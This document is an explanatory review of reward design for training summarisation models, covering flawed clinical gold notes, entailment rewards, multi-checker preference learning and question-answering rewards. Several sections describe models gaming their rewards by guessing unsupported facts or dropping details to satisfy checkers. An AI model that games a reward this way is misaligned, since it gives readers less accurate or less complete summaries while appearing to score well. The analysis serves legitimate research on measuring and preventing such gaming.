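Fox and colleagues give the 100% figure less weight than the number of discrepancies per note. They note that the auditor was a single model applying a strict rubric, and that PriMock57 notes are terse by design, which inflates the count of missing facts. They defend the audit by reporting that their fact extractor recovered 646 of 650 facts that human authors had listed for a separate set of consultations. That test measures how rarely the extractor misses a fact, but the concern here is that it lists too many, and on that set it listed 42.4 required facts per consultation, compared with the human authors' 24.1. A later pass kept only the core facts, which brought the average down to 24.8 for PriMock57 and 29.0 for ACI-Bench.

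Humans checked little of the audit. Fox, a physician, reviewed eight notes that a model had repaired and agreed that every defect was real and had been fixed. However, he could see the model's verdict, and the team acknowledges that eight cases are too few to reveal a failure rate below about a third. In a blind test of severity grades on other facts, he agreed with only three of the seven that the models had called critical. The models' count of 345 critical discrepancies in PriMock57 may therefore be too high. Fox also works for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI output and so has a commercial interest in showing that existing answer keys are unreliable.

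Studies of real visits also found large gaps in clinicians' notes. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* compares notes with recordings of 49 visits in the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Most of the notes left something out. Only 31 accurately reflected the issues that patients raised, and only 21 accurately reflected the issues that clinicians raised.

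Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, had observers shadow nine trainee emergency physicians through 180 encounters. The observers confirmed 53.2% of the verifiable body-system examinations recorded in the notes. They confirmed 38.5% of the body systems that the notes said the doctor had asked about, or 54.2% if blanket statements that all other systems were negative are excluded. The unconfirmed examinations were mostly of little relevance to the visit. For patients with abdominal or genitourinary complaints, observers could not confirm 3 of 55 recorded examinations of that region, compared with 27 of 33 of the ears, nose or throat. Berdahl and colleagues suggest that text the record system fills in automatically makes these parts of the notes prone to error.

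### Facts from outside the hospital record

Gold summaries of hospital stays may also draw on documents that the clinician had but the archive lacks. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (Adams, Shing and colleagues, 2022) used MIMIC-III, a public database of patients at a Boston hospital. The gold summary was the "brief hospital course" section of the discharge summary, and the source was every earlier note from the stay, 29 on average. Only 60% of the medical entities in the gold summaries (diagnoses, drugs, procedures and the like) appeared in the source.

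They also matched each gold sentence to at most five source sentences. They called it supported only if the source contained all its entities and its BERTScore similarity to the matched sentences was at least 0.75. This test marked 59% of about a million gold sentences as unsupported. In one, a chest tube came out "without complications", but the source mentioned only the removal. The test can be too strict, since 15% of the unsupported sentences failed on similarity alone.

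The clinicians may well have been right about most of these facts. Shing and colleagues explain that MIMIC-III guarantees only intensive-care, radiology and heart-test notes, along with the discharge summaries. A doctor writing the summary could have read a ward note that never reached the database.

*A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in discharge instructions, which explain a hospital stay to the patient. Two final-year medical students compared 100 sets of instructions written by doctors with the brief hospital course and marked 286 unsupported or wrong facts, only 15 of which contradicted the source. The researchers say that unsupported facts are common in practice and usually not errors, because the doctor may know something that nobody wrote down, or a plan may have changed just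 before discharge. They also acknowledge that checking against only one section of the record probably inflated the count.

### What a model would learn from each defect

The model can't know an unsupported fact in the gold summary, but it can guess one, and with reference F1 a guess need not be very likely to pay off. Let m be the number of claims that the generated and gold summaries share, n the number in the generated summary and g the number in the gold summary. Then

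F1 = 2m / (n + g)

If the model adds a claim that has probability p of being in the gold summary, the expected score becomes 2(m + p) / (n + 1 + g), which is higher than before whenever p is greater than F1/2. A model that scores 0.6 gains, on average, by adding any claim with more than a 30% chance of a match. If clinicians write "without complications" after half of all tube removals, this model gains on average by writing it every time, regardless of what happened to the patient.

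Omissions have the opposite effect, lowering the scores of generated notes that include correct facts. PriMock57 notes omitted nearly six material facts on average. Suppose a gold note has 20 claims, and a generated note contains all 20 plus 6 correct facts that the clinician left out. Its F1 falls from 1 to 0.87. As with the radiologists' oversights, the model will learn to repeat any omission that clinicians make regularly, such as leaving out symptoms the patient denied having.

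Isolated errors are harder for a model to learn than habitual ones because nothing in the source predicts them. A wrong dose in one gold note lowers the reward for stating the right dose in that example, but it doesn't teach the model to get other doses wrong. If clinicians habitually record a spoken "I think" as a definite diagnosis, however, the model can learn to drop the hedge. How strongly the reward encourages this depends on the checker. The radiology reward that counted "uncertain" findings as present would score "possible contusion" and "contusion" equally, while a stricter comparison would score the hedged version lower. Neither rewards the model for keeping a hedge that the gold note dropped.

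These effects are inferences, since Fox and colleagues did not train a note writer. The closest evidence comes from models trained to imitate gold summaries, without a reward. When Adams, Shing and colleagues trained a summariser on the original MIMIC-III references, 36.8% of the entities in its output were absent from the source, close to the 40% in the references. In one six-sentence summary, the model made up the last four sentences.

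Hegselmann and colleagues trained Llama 2, an open language model, on 100 of the doctors' instructions. The model then generated an instruction for a patient to increase their dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, to 1,000 mg twice a day, although the synthetic record it was given only listed metformin among the patient's medicines. The researchers class almost all the additions in this example as reasonable advice, but that is hard to accept for a change of dose that no doctor ordered.

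### The case for the clinician's note

A gold note also records an expert's choice of what matters, and a transcript contains plenty that no clinician would want in a note. Fox and colleagues accept that a concise note can legitimately leave out facts from the conversation, but they wanted a stricter standard than good clinical practice because it is easier to measure.

Some statements in a clinician's note that are missing from the transcript are inferences the clinician is supposed to make. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient who has burning stomach pain after meals and has taken ibuprofen without food every day for six months. The doctor may never say "peptic ulcer disease", but it belongs in the note as a working diagnosis.

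Researchers at Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software, used a model to write notes from 100 transcripts and had a language model judge every claim. When told to accept only what someone had explicitly said, the judge flagged 35.2% of claims as unsupported, while human annotators flagged 10.4%. The judge flagged 9.1% after it was allowed to make reasonable medical inferences and consult medical reference works. That rate is close to the annotators', but the two may have flagged different claims. Because a model wrote the notes, the study doesn't directly measure the accuracy of clinicians' own notes.

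The new instructions also allow standard phrases such as "in no acute distress" if the patient's vital signs are normal, but still prohibit any procedure or test that the transcript doesn't mention. Either rule could apply to a phrase like "lungs clear", because it reads as a routine summary of normal findings but implies an examination. Berdahl's observers often saw no examination to support such entries.

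These objections explain only some of the discrepancies that Fox's auditor found. Even if every unsupported statement was true and every omission deliberate, errors and statements made more certain than in the transcript still account for 3.7 material discrepancies per note in PriMock57 and 2.1 in ACI-Bench. Some of the diagnoses that the notes state more firmly may also be defensible, because a doctor may speak more tentatively to a patient than the evidence requires. Errors alone average 2.6 per note in PriMock57 and 1.3 in ACI-Bench.

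When a clinician's note includes a fact that the transcript doesn't state, the source of that fact matters for training. If the doctor inferred an ulcer from symptoms described in the transcript, a model can learn to make the same inference. But if the doctor read the fact in a ward note that the model wasn't given, the model can match it only by guessing, and a reward for the match would reinforce guessing even if the fact is true and useful.

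### Filtering, revising and rebuilding

The simplest remedy is to discard gold summaries with too much unsupported content. This is practical for news collections, where filtering for unsupported entities left between 66% and 99% of the examples. Filtering hospital records leaves far fewer. Shing and colleagues kept only stays with an admission note, as a sign that the record was reasonably complete, and were left with about 10% of MIMIC-III. Adams's thesis, which incorporates the 2022 work, describes data in which an average gold summary has about 50 medical entities, only 30 of which appear in the source.

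Adams, Shing and colleagues rewrote the unsupported sentences instead. They had no examples of good rewrites, so they made their own by working backwards from supported sentences:

1. One model corrupted each supported sentence by deleting a span of text and swapping in medical entities from similar sentences.
2. A second model learned to restore the original from the corrupted version and the matching source sentences. Its training also lowered the probability of corrupted outputs.
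3. This second model wrote ten revisions of each unsupported sentence, with varying amounts of copying from the source, and a similarity score picked one.

In one example, the revision deleted two cough medicines that the source didn't mention, kept the cough, and added breathing support from the source. The team then trained the same type of summariser on each version of the references.

| References used for training | Entities absent from source | Sentences judged entailed | Adjusted recall |
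|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.8% | 48.4% | 48.2% |
| Filtered: admission note required | 20.1% | 61.6% | 41.2% |
| Filtered: poorly supported ones removed | 18.4% | 61.6% | 46.9% |
| Unsupported sentences replaced by source sentences | 5.4% | 78.6% | 52.4% |
| Revised, closer to the source | 3.8% | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| Revised, more freely worded | 5.6% | 76.3% | 57.1% |

Shing's adjusted recall counts only the gold facts that the source supports. Filtering made the summaries more faithful but less complete, while revision improved both faithfulness and completeness. Some of the gain in faithfulness may come from overlap between the entity and similarity measures used to prepare the references and those used to score the results.

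Revision has a smaller lead in the human evaluation. One clinician rated summaries of ten stays from 1 to 5. Consistency with the source averaged 1.5 with the original references, 3.2 with filtered ones and 3.5 with the more freely worded revisions. Coherence fell from 3.5 with the originals to 2.7 with the revisions, perhaps because the method rewrites each sentence without considering the sentences around it.

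Hegselmann and colleagues cleaned their 100 examples by hand, after each student had spent about 30 hours annotating. In a test on 20 cases, training Llama 2 on the cleaned set reduced unsupported or wrong facts from 2.60 to 1.55 per summary. Missing key facts barely changed, from 3.77 to 3.73, as expected when cleaning only removes or replaces what the doctor wrote. GPT-4's summaries averaged 0.70 unsupported or wrong facts when the prompt included five original examples, 0.40 with five cleaned ones and 0.45 with none. The doctors' uncleaned examples may therefore have been worse than no examples, though the differences are small.

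Fox and colleagues rebuilt the gold notes from the transcripts to restore omitted facts as well. A model used the fact list to revise each clinician's note with minimal changes to its style, making an average of 18.7 edits per PriMock57 note and 15.7 per ACI-Bench note. After up to two rounds of correction, 17 of the 98 notes still failed the strictest check.

Rebuilding can also introduce the kind of faults it is meant to remove. With the first extraction prompt, 19 of the 57 PriMock57 fact lists still had material faults after revision, partly because the model turned garbled audio into confident statements. Changes to the prompt, the input and the rules for rejecting a list reduced that number to four.

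Rebuilding a reference also replaces many of the clinician's choices about what to include with a model's choices. A reward that compares summaries with the rebuilt reference would still be reference-grounded in form, but its standard would come from a model's reading of the source.

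## Entailment by the source as a reward

Calculating a reward without the gold summary keeps the gold summary's errors out of it. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trained news summarisers with a reward that depends only on the article and the generated summary. Their models are several generations old and wrote one-sentence summaries, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. Later source-grounded rewards followed the design's pattern, and its side effects have recurred.

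### How the reward works

The team started with T5, a Google language model, and first trained it in the ordinary way to imitate gold summaries. This supervised model was the starting point for reinforcement learning. The checker was another T5 model, with 11 billion parameters, that other researchers had trained to judge entailment. It reads an article x and a complete summary y, then outputs "1" if the article entails the summary and "0" if not. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the checker gives to "1":

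r_ent = log Pr(entailed | x, y)

The checker is designed for grammatical text and can't score half a sentence, so the program gives this reward only at the last token, the end-of-summary marker. Every earlier token gets zero. The logarithm of the entailment probability is 0 at 100%, −0.7 at 50% and −4.6 at 1%, so the penalty is much larger for a confident rejection than for an uncertain one.

A second term applies to every token. It compares the token's probability p under the model in training with its probability p₀ under the supervised model:

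r_KL = log(p₀ / p)

Averaged over the model's own outputs, this is the KL penalty with its minus sign included. A weight α balances the two terms:

r = (1 − α) · r_ent + α · r_KL

Roit and colleagues used α = 0.1 for light regularisation and α = 0.2 for heavier regularisation. They also sampled words more randomly in the light setting, so α isn't the only difference between the two.

A small change in α has a large effect. In theory, the optimal model under this reward gives each summary a probability proportional to the supervised model's probability multiplied by Pr(entailed)^((1 − α)/α). The exponent is 9 for α = 0.1 and 4 for α = 0.2. Relative to a summary with Pr(entailed) = 1, a summary with Pr(entailed) = 0.5 is therefore down-weighted by a factor of 512 under the lighter regularisation (α = 0.1), but only 16 under the heavier regularisation (α = 0.2).

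Neither the entailment reward nor the KL term uses a gold summary, so the reinforcement learning can use articles that nobody has summarised. Gold summaries still influence the new model indirectly, because the supervised model was trained on them and the KL term keeps the new model close to it.

### Why XSum was a fitting test

XSum is a collection of about 200,000 BBC news articles, with the opening sentence of each article used as the gold summary and the rest as the source. A journalist has no reason to repeat every detail of the opening sentence later in the article, so the gold summary often contains a name, age or place that the source lacks. Earlier research found that the source entails only about 20% of the gold summaries. This resembles the problem of unrecorded facts in hospital archives but is more severe, and rewarding a model for agreeing with these gold summaries would likewise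 encourage it to guess.

The table gives the results for the largest model, which also had 11 billion parameters. Human raters judged summaries of 100 test articles, with three raters per summary. Attribution means that the article supports everything in the summary, salience means that the summary captures a main idea of the article, and conciseness means that the summary contains only necessary details.

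| Training | Entailed, per checker | ROUGE-L | Length in tokens | Summary words found in article | Attribution | Salience | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 63.9% | 37.6 | 21.7 | 68.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% |
| Supervised, on entailed gold summaries only | 74.5% | 36.2 | 20.7 | 69.2% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 34.3% |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.2 | 83.2% | 37.3 | 20.1 | 72.1% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% |
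| Entailment reward, α = 0.1 | 94.7% | 34.8 | 17.7 | 75.0% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% |
| Gold summaries | | | | | 23.6% | 62.6% | 30.3% |

With light regularisation, attribution doubled, and the margins of error (about 5 to 6 points either way) are too small to explain the change. Using the same checker as a filter, to discard the gold summaries it rejected, raised attribution by only 4 points (second row), so the checker was much more useful as a reward.

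The checker was also far more lenient than the raters. It accepted 60% of the gold summaries in the training set, whereas the raters found full support for 23.6% of those they saw. The checker accepted 94.7% of the trained model's summaries, and the raters accepted 56.6%. By majority vote, 39 of the 100 summaries from the lightly regularised model contained something the article didn't support. In 28 of these it was a small addition such as a name, number, place or role. One summary called a man an ambassador, though the article gave his name without his job. The checker had accepted most of these additions. Roit and colleagues suggest that it may have drawn on facts learned in its own training. A medical checker could fail in the same way by accepting "has diabetes" for a patient whose record lists metformin but no diagnosis.

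### Why ROUGE fell while salience rose

Salience rose from 61.6% to 78.0% even though ROUGE-L fell from 37.6 to 34.8, which would normally suggest that the summaries had lost important content. ROUGE-L measures agreement with the gold summary, and on XSum that is a poor guide to an article's main idea. Raters judged that only 62.6% of the gold summaries captured a main idea. A model that reproduced them word for word would have a perfect ROUGE-L score but a lower salience score than the lightly regularised model.

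Unsupported details also add to word overlap. If gold summaries often give a person's age, a supervised model learns to supply one, and "year-old" matches the gold summary even when the number is wrong. A model trained with the entailment reward learns to drop the age, which lowers the overlap but keeps the main idea and may make it easier to recognise.

A second experiment supports this explanation. Roit and colleagues applied the light setting to TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with short summaries written by the posters. The supervised model's summaries already passed the checker 94.1% of the time, which suggests that the gold summaries in TL;DR had taught it to invent much less. Training with the reward raised the pass rate to 99.4% and left ROUGE-L at 29.1.

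The salience question was also quite easy to satisfy, because a summary only had to capture a main idea, not include everything important. That is a reasonable test for one sentence about a news story, but a discharge summary has to include many separate facts. Higher salience on XSum is therefore weak evidence that an entailment reward would preserve those facts.

### The advantage of saying less

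Roit and colleagues tracked how summaries of 200 articles changed during training with heavier regularisation, and examined 60 in which the checker's verdict had changed, mostly from rejection to acceptance. In 27 of these, the model had left out a detail, such as a time, a place or a reason. In 13, it had replaced a detail with something broader. For example, one summary first said that two astronauts had "landed in Florida" and later that they had "returned to Earth". Another first reported two arrests on suspicion of manslaughter after a boy's death at a water park, and later mentioned the arrests but not the suspected crime.

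Even a perfect checker would never lower the reward for these omissions, because an article that entails a statement with two details also entails the statement with either detail removed. It would raise the reward whenever the deleted detail was wrong. If the checker gives each of two details an independent 80% chance of being supported, the reward is log 0.64, or −0.45, for including both and log 0.8, or −0.22, for including one, so the model gains by dropping a detail that is probably true.

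Only the KL term discourages the model from writing shorter, less detailed summaries, and it can preserve only the length and detail that the supervised model had. It worked less well in small models. In the heavier setting, the two larger models' summaries changed only slightly in length, but those of the smallest, with 220 million parameters, shrank to about half the length of the gold summaries. Roit and colleagues call this hacking the reward and suggest that a larger starting model may be better at giving low probability to summaries that have lost information.

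### Long sources and clinical language

A news article fits into a checker's input, but a hospital record may not. A checker may also judge less accurately when given more text. Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Perspective Abstractive Answer Summarization*, measured this effect on 377 news examples, each with one faithful and one unfaithful summary sentence. The checker scored the faithful sentence higher in 89.8% of cases when given only the relevant source sentence, and in 78.6% when given the whole article. Starting the article at the relevant sentence didn't help, so the checker's input limit wasn't the only problem.

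In training, nobody is there to pick out the relevant sentence. Fabbri and colleagues instead had the checker compare each summary sentence with every source sentence and keep the highest score:

score = average over summary sentences of [ the highest Pr(source sentence entails summary sentence) ]

This raised accuracy to 85.0%. When the score was used as a reward for summarising answers from an internet forum, measured entailment rose from 48.1 to 56.7 and ROUGE-L fell by only 0.2.

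Splitting the source also causes problems in medical records. A claim that kidney function worsened over a week may need two laboratory results from different notes, and neither entails it alone. A sentence from Monday's note, "started on vancomycin", can support a claim that the patient is taking the drug even if Wednesday's note records that it was stopped. Taking the highest score also gives a false claim more chances to pass as the record gets longer. If a checker wrongly matched a false claim with 1% of source sentences, independently, the claim would pass 18% of the time with 20 sentences and 99% of the time with 500. Real errors aren't independent, so the pass rate would rise more slowly, but it would still rise.

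Clinical language adds further ways for a general-purpose checker to go wrong. How often each occurs is a separate question, but the following examples show what the checker would have to know:

- "0.5 g" and "500 mg" are the same dose, whereas "5 mg" and "5 mcg" look almost alike and differ by a factor of a thousand.
- In "no fever, cough or rash", the word "no" applies to all three symptoms. "Denies chest pain" is a negation too, and "rule out embolism" means that the diagnosis is still open.
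- "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate.
- A creatinine level that doubles in two days meets the usual definition of acute kidney injury, even if no note contains that phrase.

Accepting a false claim does nothing to discourage the model from making it, while rejecting a true one encourages the model to delete the claim or copy the source's exact words. A model whose checker can't convert units would learn not to convert them, and one whose checker can't follow a medical inference would learn to list laboratory values without the diagnosis. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, allowing reasonable inferences cut the share of claims that the judge flagged from 35.2% to 9.1%, but this looser standard could also let through an inference that no doctor made.

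A checker's score on a general entailment test is a poor guide to how well it will judge summaries. Fabbri and colleagues compared two checkers that scored 90.2% and 89.9% on a standard entailment test. On the summary-ranking test, with the relevant sentence supplied, they scored 89.8% and 71.9% respectively. A developer would therefore need to test a medical checker on medical summaries, ideally against clinicians' annotations.

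### Entailment rewards for clinical studies

Tang, Cohan and Gerstein (2023), in *Aligning Factual Consistency for Clinical Studies Summarization through Reinforcement Learning*, ran a test of this kind before choosing their rewards for two tasks. In the first, a model writes the conclusion of a randomised trial's abstract from the rest of the abstract. In the second, it writes the conclusions of a systematic review from the titles and abstracts of about ten trials. The training sets contained about 190,000 abstracts for the first task and 3,619 reviews for the second.

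Two crowd workers and one medical student rated the factual consistency of each of 200 summaries on a ten-point scale. Tang and colleagues correlated the average rating with several automatic scores. DAE, which checks whether the source entails the grammatical relations between words in the summary, had a correlation of 0.57 on trial conclusions but only 0.21 on reviews. The correlations were 0.55 and 0.31 for QAFactEval, which compares answers to questions, and 0.53 and 0.38 for QuestEval, another question-based score.

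They trained a summariser called ConFiT with each score in turn as the reward, and kept ordinary training on the gold summaries as part of the objective.

| Reward | Trial conclusions: human rating | Trial conclusions: DAE | Reviews: human rating | Reviews: DAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 0.759 | 6.3 | 0.741 |
| DAE | 7.3 | 0.775 | 6.3 | 0.751 |
| QAFactEval | 7.3 | 0.763 | 7.3 | 0.744 |
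| QuestEval | 7.1 | 0.760 | 7.0 | 0.744 |

The entailment reward raised the human rating by a full point on trial conclusions but not at all on reviews, where its correlation with the ratings had been weakest. This fits the idea that a reward helps only to the extent that its checker's scores match readers' judgments, although three rewards on two tasks can't establish it. The size of the gains is puzzling because the DAE score rose by only 0.016 on trial conclusions, and QuestEval produced nearly as large a gain in the human rating while moving DAE by less than 0.002. Tang and colleagues question whether such slight changes in the metrics reflect better factuality. They give no margins of error, and two of the three ratings behind each average came from people without medical training.

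In their comparison of different models, human raters gave the highest marks to GPT-3, which wrote its summaries without training on the task. DAE gave GPT-3 the lowest score of the four models on both tasks. Training on such a score could push a model away from the kind of summary that readers judged most accurate.

One published example of how the reward can remove an error comes from a review of treatments for vomiting in children with gastroenteritis. In one trial, patients given ondansetron had fewer episodes of vomiting than those given placebo (P = 0.048), and more of them stopped vomiting (58% compared with 17%). The original ConFiT summary attached the P value to the percentages instead of the number of episodes. It also described the drug as oral, though this trial had given it intravenously. After reinforcement learning, the summary stated that ondansetron is effective and well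 tolerated, with no P value, percentage or route of administration. A clinician choosing between an oral and an intravenous dose would have to go back to the trials. Tang and colleagues count the new summary as free of factual errors and describe the example as representative. If so, the model may have become more accurate partly by being less specific, as on XSum.

### Several imperfect checkers at once

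Since every checker has blind spots, an obvious remedy is to combine several and trust them only where they agree. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, do this with preference pairs instead of a numerical reward. The method needs only source documents:

1. The model writes two similar summaries of each document. They are either the two most probable ones from a search over many candidates, or the most probable one and another written by picking the likeliest word at each step.
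2. Two metrics score both summaries against the source. SBERTScore measures how similar in meaning each summary sentence is to its closest source sentence. SummaC combines entailment scores for pairs of sentences.
3. If both metrics prefer the same summary, the pair goes into the training set. If they disagree, the program discards it.
4. The model trains on the remaining pairs with DPO.

The two summaries are deliberately similar, because when they differ by only a few words, the preference is more likely to concern a fact than style. Between 27% and 37% of the pairs failed the agreement test, depending on the model and the documents.

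Ye and colleagues tested four models on XSum and TL;DR and measured the results with AlignScore, an entailment metric they had not used in training. For 500 documents from each collection, they also had a small version of ChatGPT choose between summaries from before and after training.

| Model | XSum: AlignScore | XSum: trained version preferred | TL;DR: AlignScore | TL;DR: trained version preferred |
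|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, 0.4 billion parameters | 61.9 → 86.6 | 51.4% | 84.9 → 94.2 | 47.2% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 59.7 → 75.8 | 44.2% | 89.6 → 93.8 | 46.8% |
| LLaMA-3.2, 3 billion | 86.1 → 88.7 | 42.0% | 91.4 → 93.5 | 43.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled), 7 billion | 82.5 → 83.2 | 39.0% | 89.1 → 90.9 | 40.8% |

The gains were large for the two older models and small for the newer ones, which had less room to improve. Using two metrics was safer than using one, since LLaMA and DeepSeek sometimes ended up below their starting scores with a single metric. Discarding pairs on which the metrics disagreed helped less consistently than Ye and colleagues suggest. Compared with using both metrics and keeping every pair, it raised AlignScore in 11 of 16 settings and lowered it in 5, including all four settings for BART and GPT-J on TL;DR. The largest gain was 8.1 points, for BART on XSum, and the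 largest loss was 1.9.

ChatGPT preferred the earlier summaries in seven of the eight comparisons, mostly because they contained more detail. Ye and colleagues describe the missing details as partly unnecessary. But they had instructed ChatGPT to favour the most important points and mark down irrelevant details, so its choices suggest that at least some of the missing details mattered.

This is the same drift towards saying less, and agreement between metrics didn't prevent it. Ye and colleagues didn't test for gaming directly. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) came closer in *Helping or Herding?*, which repeated the XSum task with five checkers. They trained five T5 models from scratch with different random starting points and samples of text, then trained each to judge entailment. They combined the five scores in several ways, one of which subtracts the standard deviation from the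 mean to lower the reward when the scores differ.

Combining checkers brought clear gains on two other tasks but only small ones on XSum. The summaries quickly became shorter and contained fewer numbers, whether the model was trained on one checker or on the average of all five. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that training can push a model into writing text unlike anything the checkers were trained on, and the checkers then all make the same mistake. A simpler reason for the short summaries is that a statement without a number is easier to support than the same statement with one, so good checkers should agree in scoring it higher.

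Disagreement between checkers can therefore limit gaming that exploits one checker's quirks, but not gaming that raises every checker's score. The two checkers that Ye and colleagues used differ from each other more than five versions of T5 do, but neither measures whether a summary omits facts from the source. If one summary scores higher than another on both metrics because it leaves out a doubtful detail, the pair of summaries passes the agreement test, and training on that pair teaches the model to omit such details.

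Some of the stability they report may come from the fixed training pairs instead. When they first used metric scores directly as rewards, training often destroyed the model's existing abilities unless both the model and the metric were large. This never happened with preference pairs. The model writes the pairs before training begins, so training can't keep rewarding new text that the metrics overrate. Fixed pairs don't rule out gaming, though. Hein and colleagues found that DPO more than doubled the length of their X-ray reports. Disagreement between metrics would protect against omission only if at least one of them measured what the summary leaves out.

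## Question answering as a reward: who writes the questions

A reward based on question answering can detect information missing from a summary, which an entailment checker can't do because it checks only the statements the summary contains. The program writes questions about one text, answers them from another and gives credit for matching answers. The text used to write the questions determines whether the reward measures accuracy or coverage. In Tang and colleagues' experiment on systematic reviews, both question-based rewards raised the human ratings, but the entailment reward didn't.

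### From questions to a score

Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, describe an early metric of this kind, called QAGS. (They are not the team behind HiMed-RL.) It works in four steps:

1. A program picks out ten names and noun phrases from the summary as candidate answers.
2. A question-writing model produces ten questions for each of them. A filter removes duplicates, fragments and questions that the summary can't answer, and keeps the 20 most probable of the rest.
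3. An answering model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source. It either copies a span of text or returns "no answer".
4. The program computes the F1 of the words that the two answers share, and averages it over the questions.

On one collection of news summaries, the score correlated at 0.55 with crowd workers' judgments of factual consistency, compared with 0.30 for the best word-overlap score. On XSum the correlations were only 0.17 and 0.13, even though Wang and colleagues had put the gold summary back into each article to restore the missing names.

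They also checked 400 of the XSum questions by hand. About 9% made no sense. The answering model was wrong in 32.5% of cases when it answered from the article and in 1.75% when it answered from the one-sentence summary. In another 8%, both answers were right but the comparison failed to match them. For example, when the question was where some mummified birds were found, the article's answer was "six separate catacombs" and the summary's was "ancient Egypt", which score zero because they share no words.

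Word overlap can also give credit for a wrong answer. In another of their examples, an attacker is Usman Khan in the article but Faisal Khan in the summary. Half the words match, so the F1 is 0.5. Similarly, "20 mg" would score 0.5 against a correct answer of "40 mg", while "0.04 g", the correct dose in grams, would score zero. A model trained on this score would learn to keep the source's wording. Wang and colleagues expect summaries made of copied sentences to score almost perfectly.

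### Three places to get the questions

QAGS generates questions from the summary and checks the answers against the source, so it measures source precision. Facts missing from the summary produce no questions. Wang and colleagues say that QAGS doesn't measure recall and recommend using it alongside other metrics.

A reward can instead measure coverage by taking questions from the source and answering them from the summary. QuestEval, one of the two rewards in Tang's experiment, takes questions from each text and answers them from the other. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of factual-consistency metrics, explains that QuestEval does this to measure relevance as well as consistency.

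If the questions come from the gold summary, the reward is reference-grounded. *Reinforced Extractive Summarization with Question-Focused Rewards* (2018) blanked out one word in each sentence of a human-written abstract, then rewarded summaries extracted from the source for containing enough information to fill the blanks. The answer key comes from the human abstract, so any errors in the abstract carry over to the key.

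A later reward added several safeguards. In *Guiding Extractive Summarization with Question-Answering Rewards* (2019), the formula is

R = R_c + γR_a + αR_f + βR_l

R_c is the average log-probability of the correct answers given the summary. R_a measures word overlap with the gold summary, R_f measures fluency, and R_l keeps the length near a target. The last three terms limit how much a model can raise R_c by making the summary less readable.

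### A changed dose and a lung nodule

Suppose a patient with heart failure takes 20 mg a day of furosemide, a drug that removes excess fluid. The hospital doctors raise the dose to 40 mg. A chest scan also shows a 7 mm nodule in the right lung, and the radiologist recommends another scan in six months in case it is an early cancer. The doctor's gold summary gives the new dose but omits the nodule. The model writes: "Admitted with heart failure. Discharged on furosemide 20 mg daily."

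| Questions from | Answered from | Wrong dose | Missing nodule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated summary | Hospital record | Detected | Missed |
| Hospital record | Generated summary | Detected if a question asks for the dose | Detected if a question asks about the nodule |
| Gold summary | Generated summary | Detected if a question asks for the dose | Missed, because the gold summary omits it |

The generated summary states a dose, so a question about it is likely. "What dose of furosemide was the patient discharged on?" gets "20 mg" from the summary and "40 mg" from the record, which exposes the error. But if the question is "What dose of furosemide did the patient take?", the record contains two correct answers, and an answering model that picks the earlier one, 20 mg, will miss the error. Wang and colleagues saw a few such cases, where a question had one answer in the summary but several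 in the article. If the summary had left out the dose, questions written from it would not have revealed the omission.

Only a question written from the record and about the nodule can reveal that the summary left it out. If the record contains 400 facts and the program picks 20 at random to write questions about, the nodule has a 5% chance of being included. Over a long training run, questions about the nodule would come up about as often as questions about the patient's diet, so the reward would not favor including the nodule over the diet when space is short. Checking a fixed list of required facts would avoid this, but someone has to decide what goes on the list.

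### Training on questions about whole papers

*MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) trains a summariser with questions from the source. The model reads a scientific paper from the arXiv preprint server in chunks of about 500 tokens. After each chunk, it rewrites a summary of at most 500 tokens. It sees only its previous summary and the new chunk, so it can't recover a fact it has dropped unless the paper repeats it. The test papers average almost 25 chunks, so the final summary is about a twenty-fifth the length of the paper.

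Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash reads each full paper and writes five multiple-choice questions, following instructions that each question should require information from several sections. Gemini 2.5 Flash then answers them from the final summary alone, choosing one of four answers or "insufficient information". A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1/3 and an abstention 0, so random guessing averages zero. The summariser never sees the questions. The reward uses no gold summary, but the questions serve part of the same purpose because they determine which facts count.

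A single score after 20 chunks says little about which update lost a fact. Jeong and colleagues therefore add two terms after every chunk. Both come from a critic, another copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash that they trained on good, vague and deliberately false summaries. If q is the probability that the critic assigns, the terms are

answer term = average over the answers of [ log q(answer | summary) − log q(answer | no summary) ]

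consistency term = average over the summary's tokens of [ log q(token | previous summary and new chunk) − log q(token | neither) ]

The answer term resembles R_c in the 2019 reward, with a correction for guessing. If the critic assigns an answer the same probability with or without the summary, the summary receives no reward for that answer. Before training, this correction raised the log-probability's correlation with the question score from 0.05 to 0.32.

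The consistency term is meant to stop the model from inventing text that fits the likely answers. It compares the new summary only with the previous summary and the new chunk of the paper, so an error in the previous summary can count as support for repeating it.

The program converts each term to a number between −0.5 and 0.5, weights the answer term by 0.30 and the consistency term by 0.11, and adds them to get r̂. The reward for the update after chunk t is

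Gₜ = Σ from k = t to T of 0.9^(k − t) · (Rₖ + 0.1 · λ · r̂ₖ)

T is the last chunk, and Rₖ is the score on the questions at the last chunk and zero at earlier ones. The factor λ is 1 for the first 450 of 1,000 training steps and falls to 0 by step 600, so the last 400 steps use only the question score. The method generates eight summaries of each paper and, as in GRPO, compares each one's reward with the others'.

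### What MaxIM improved

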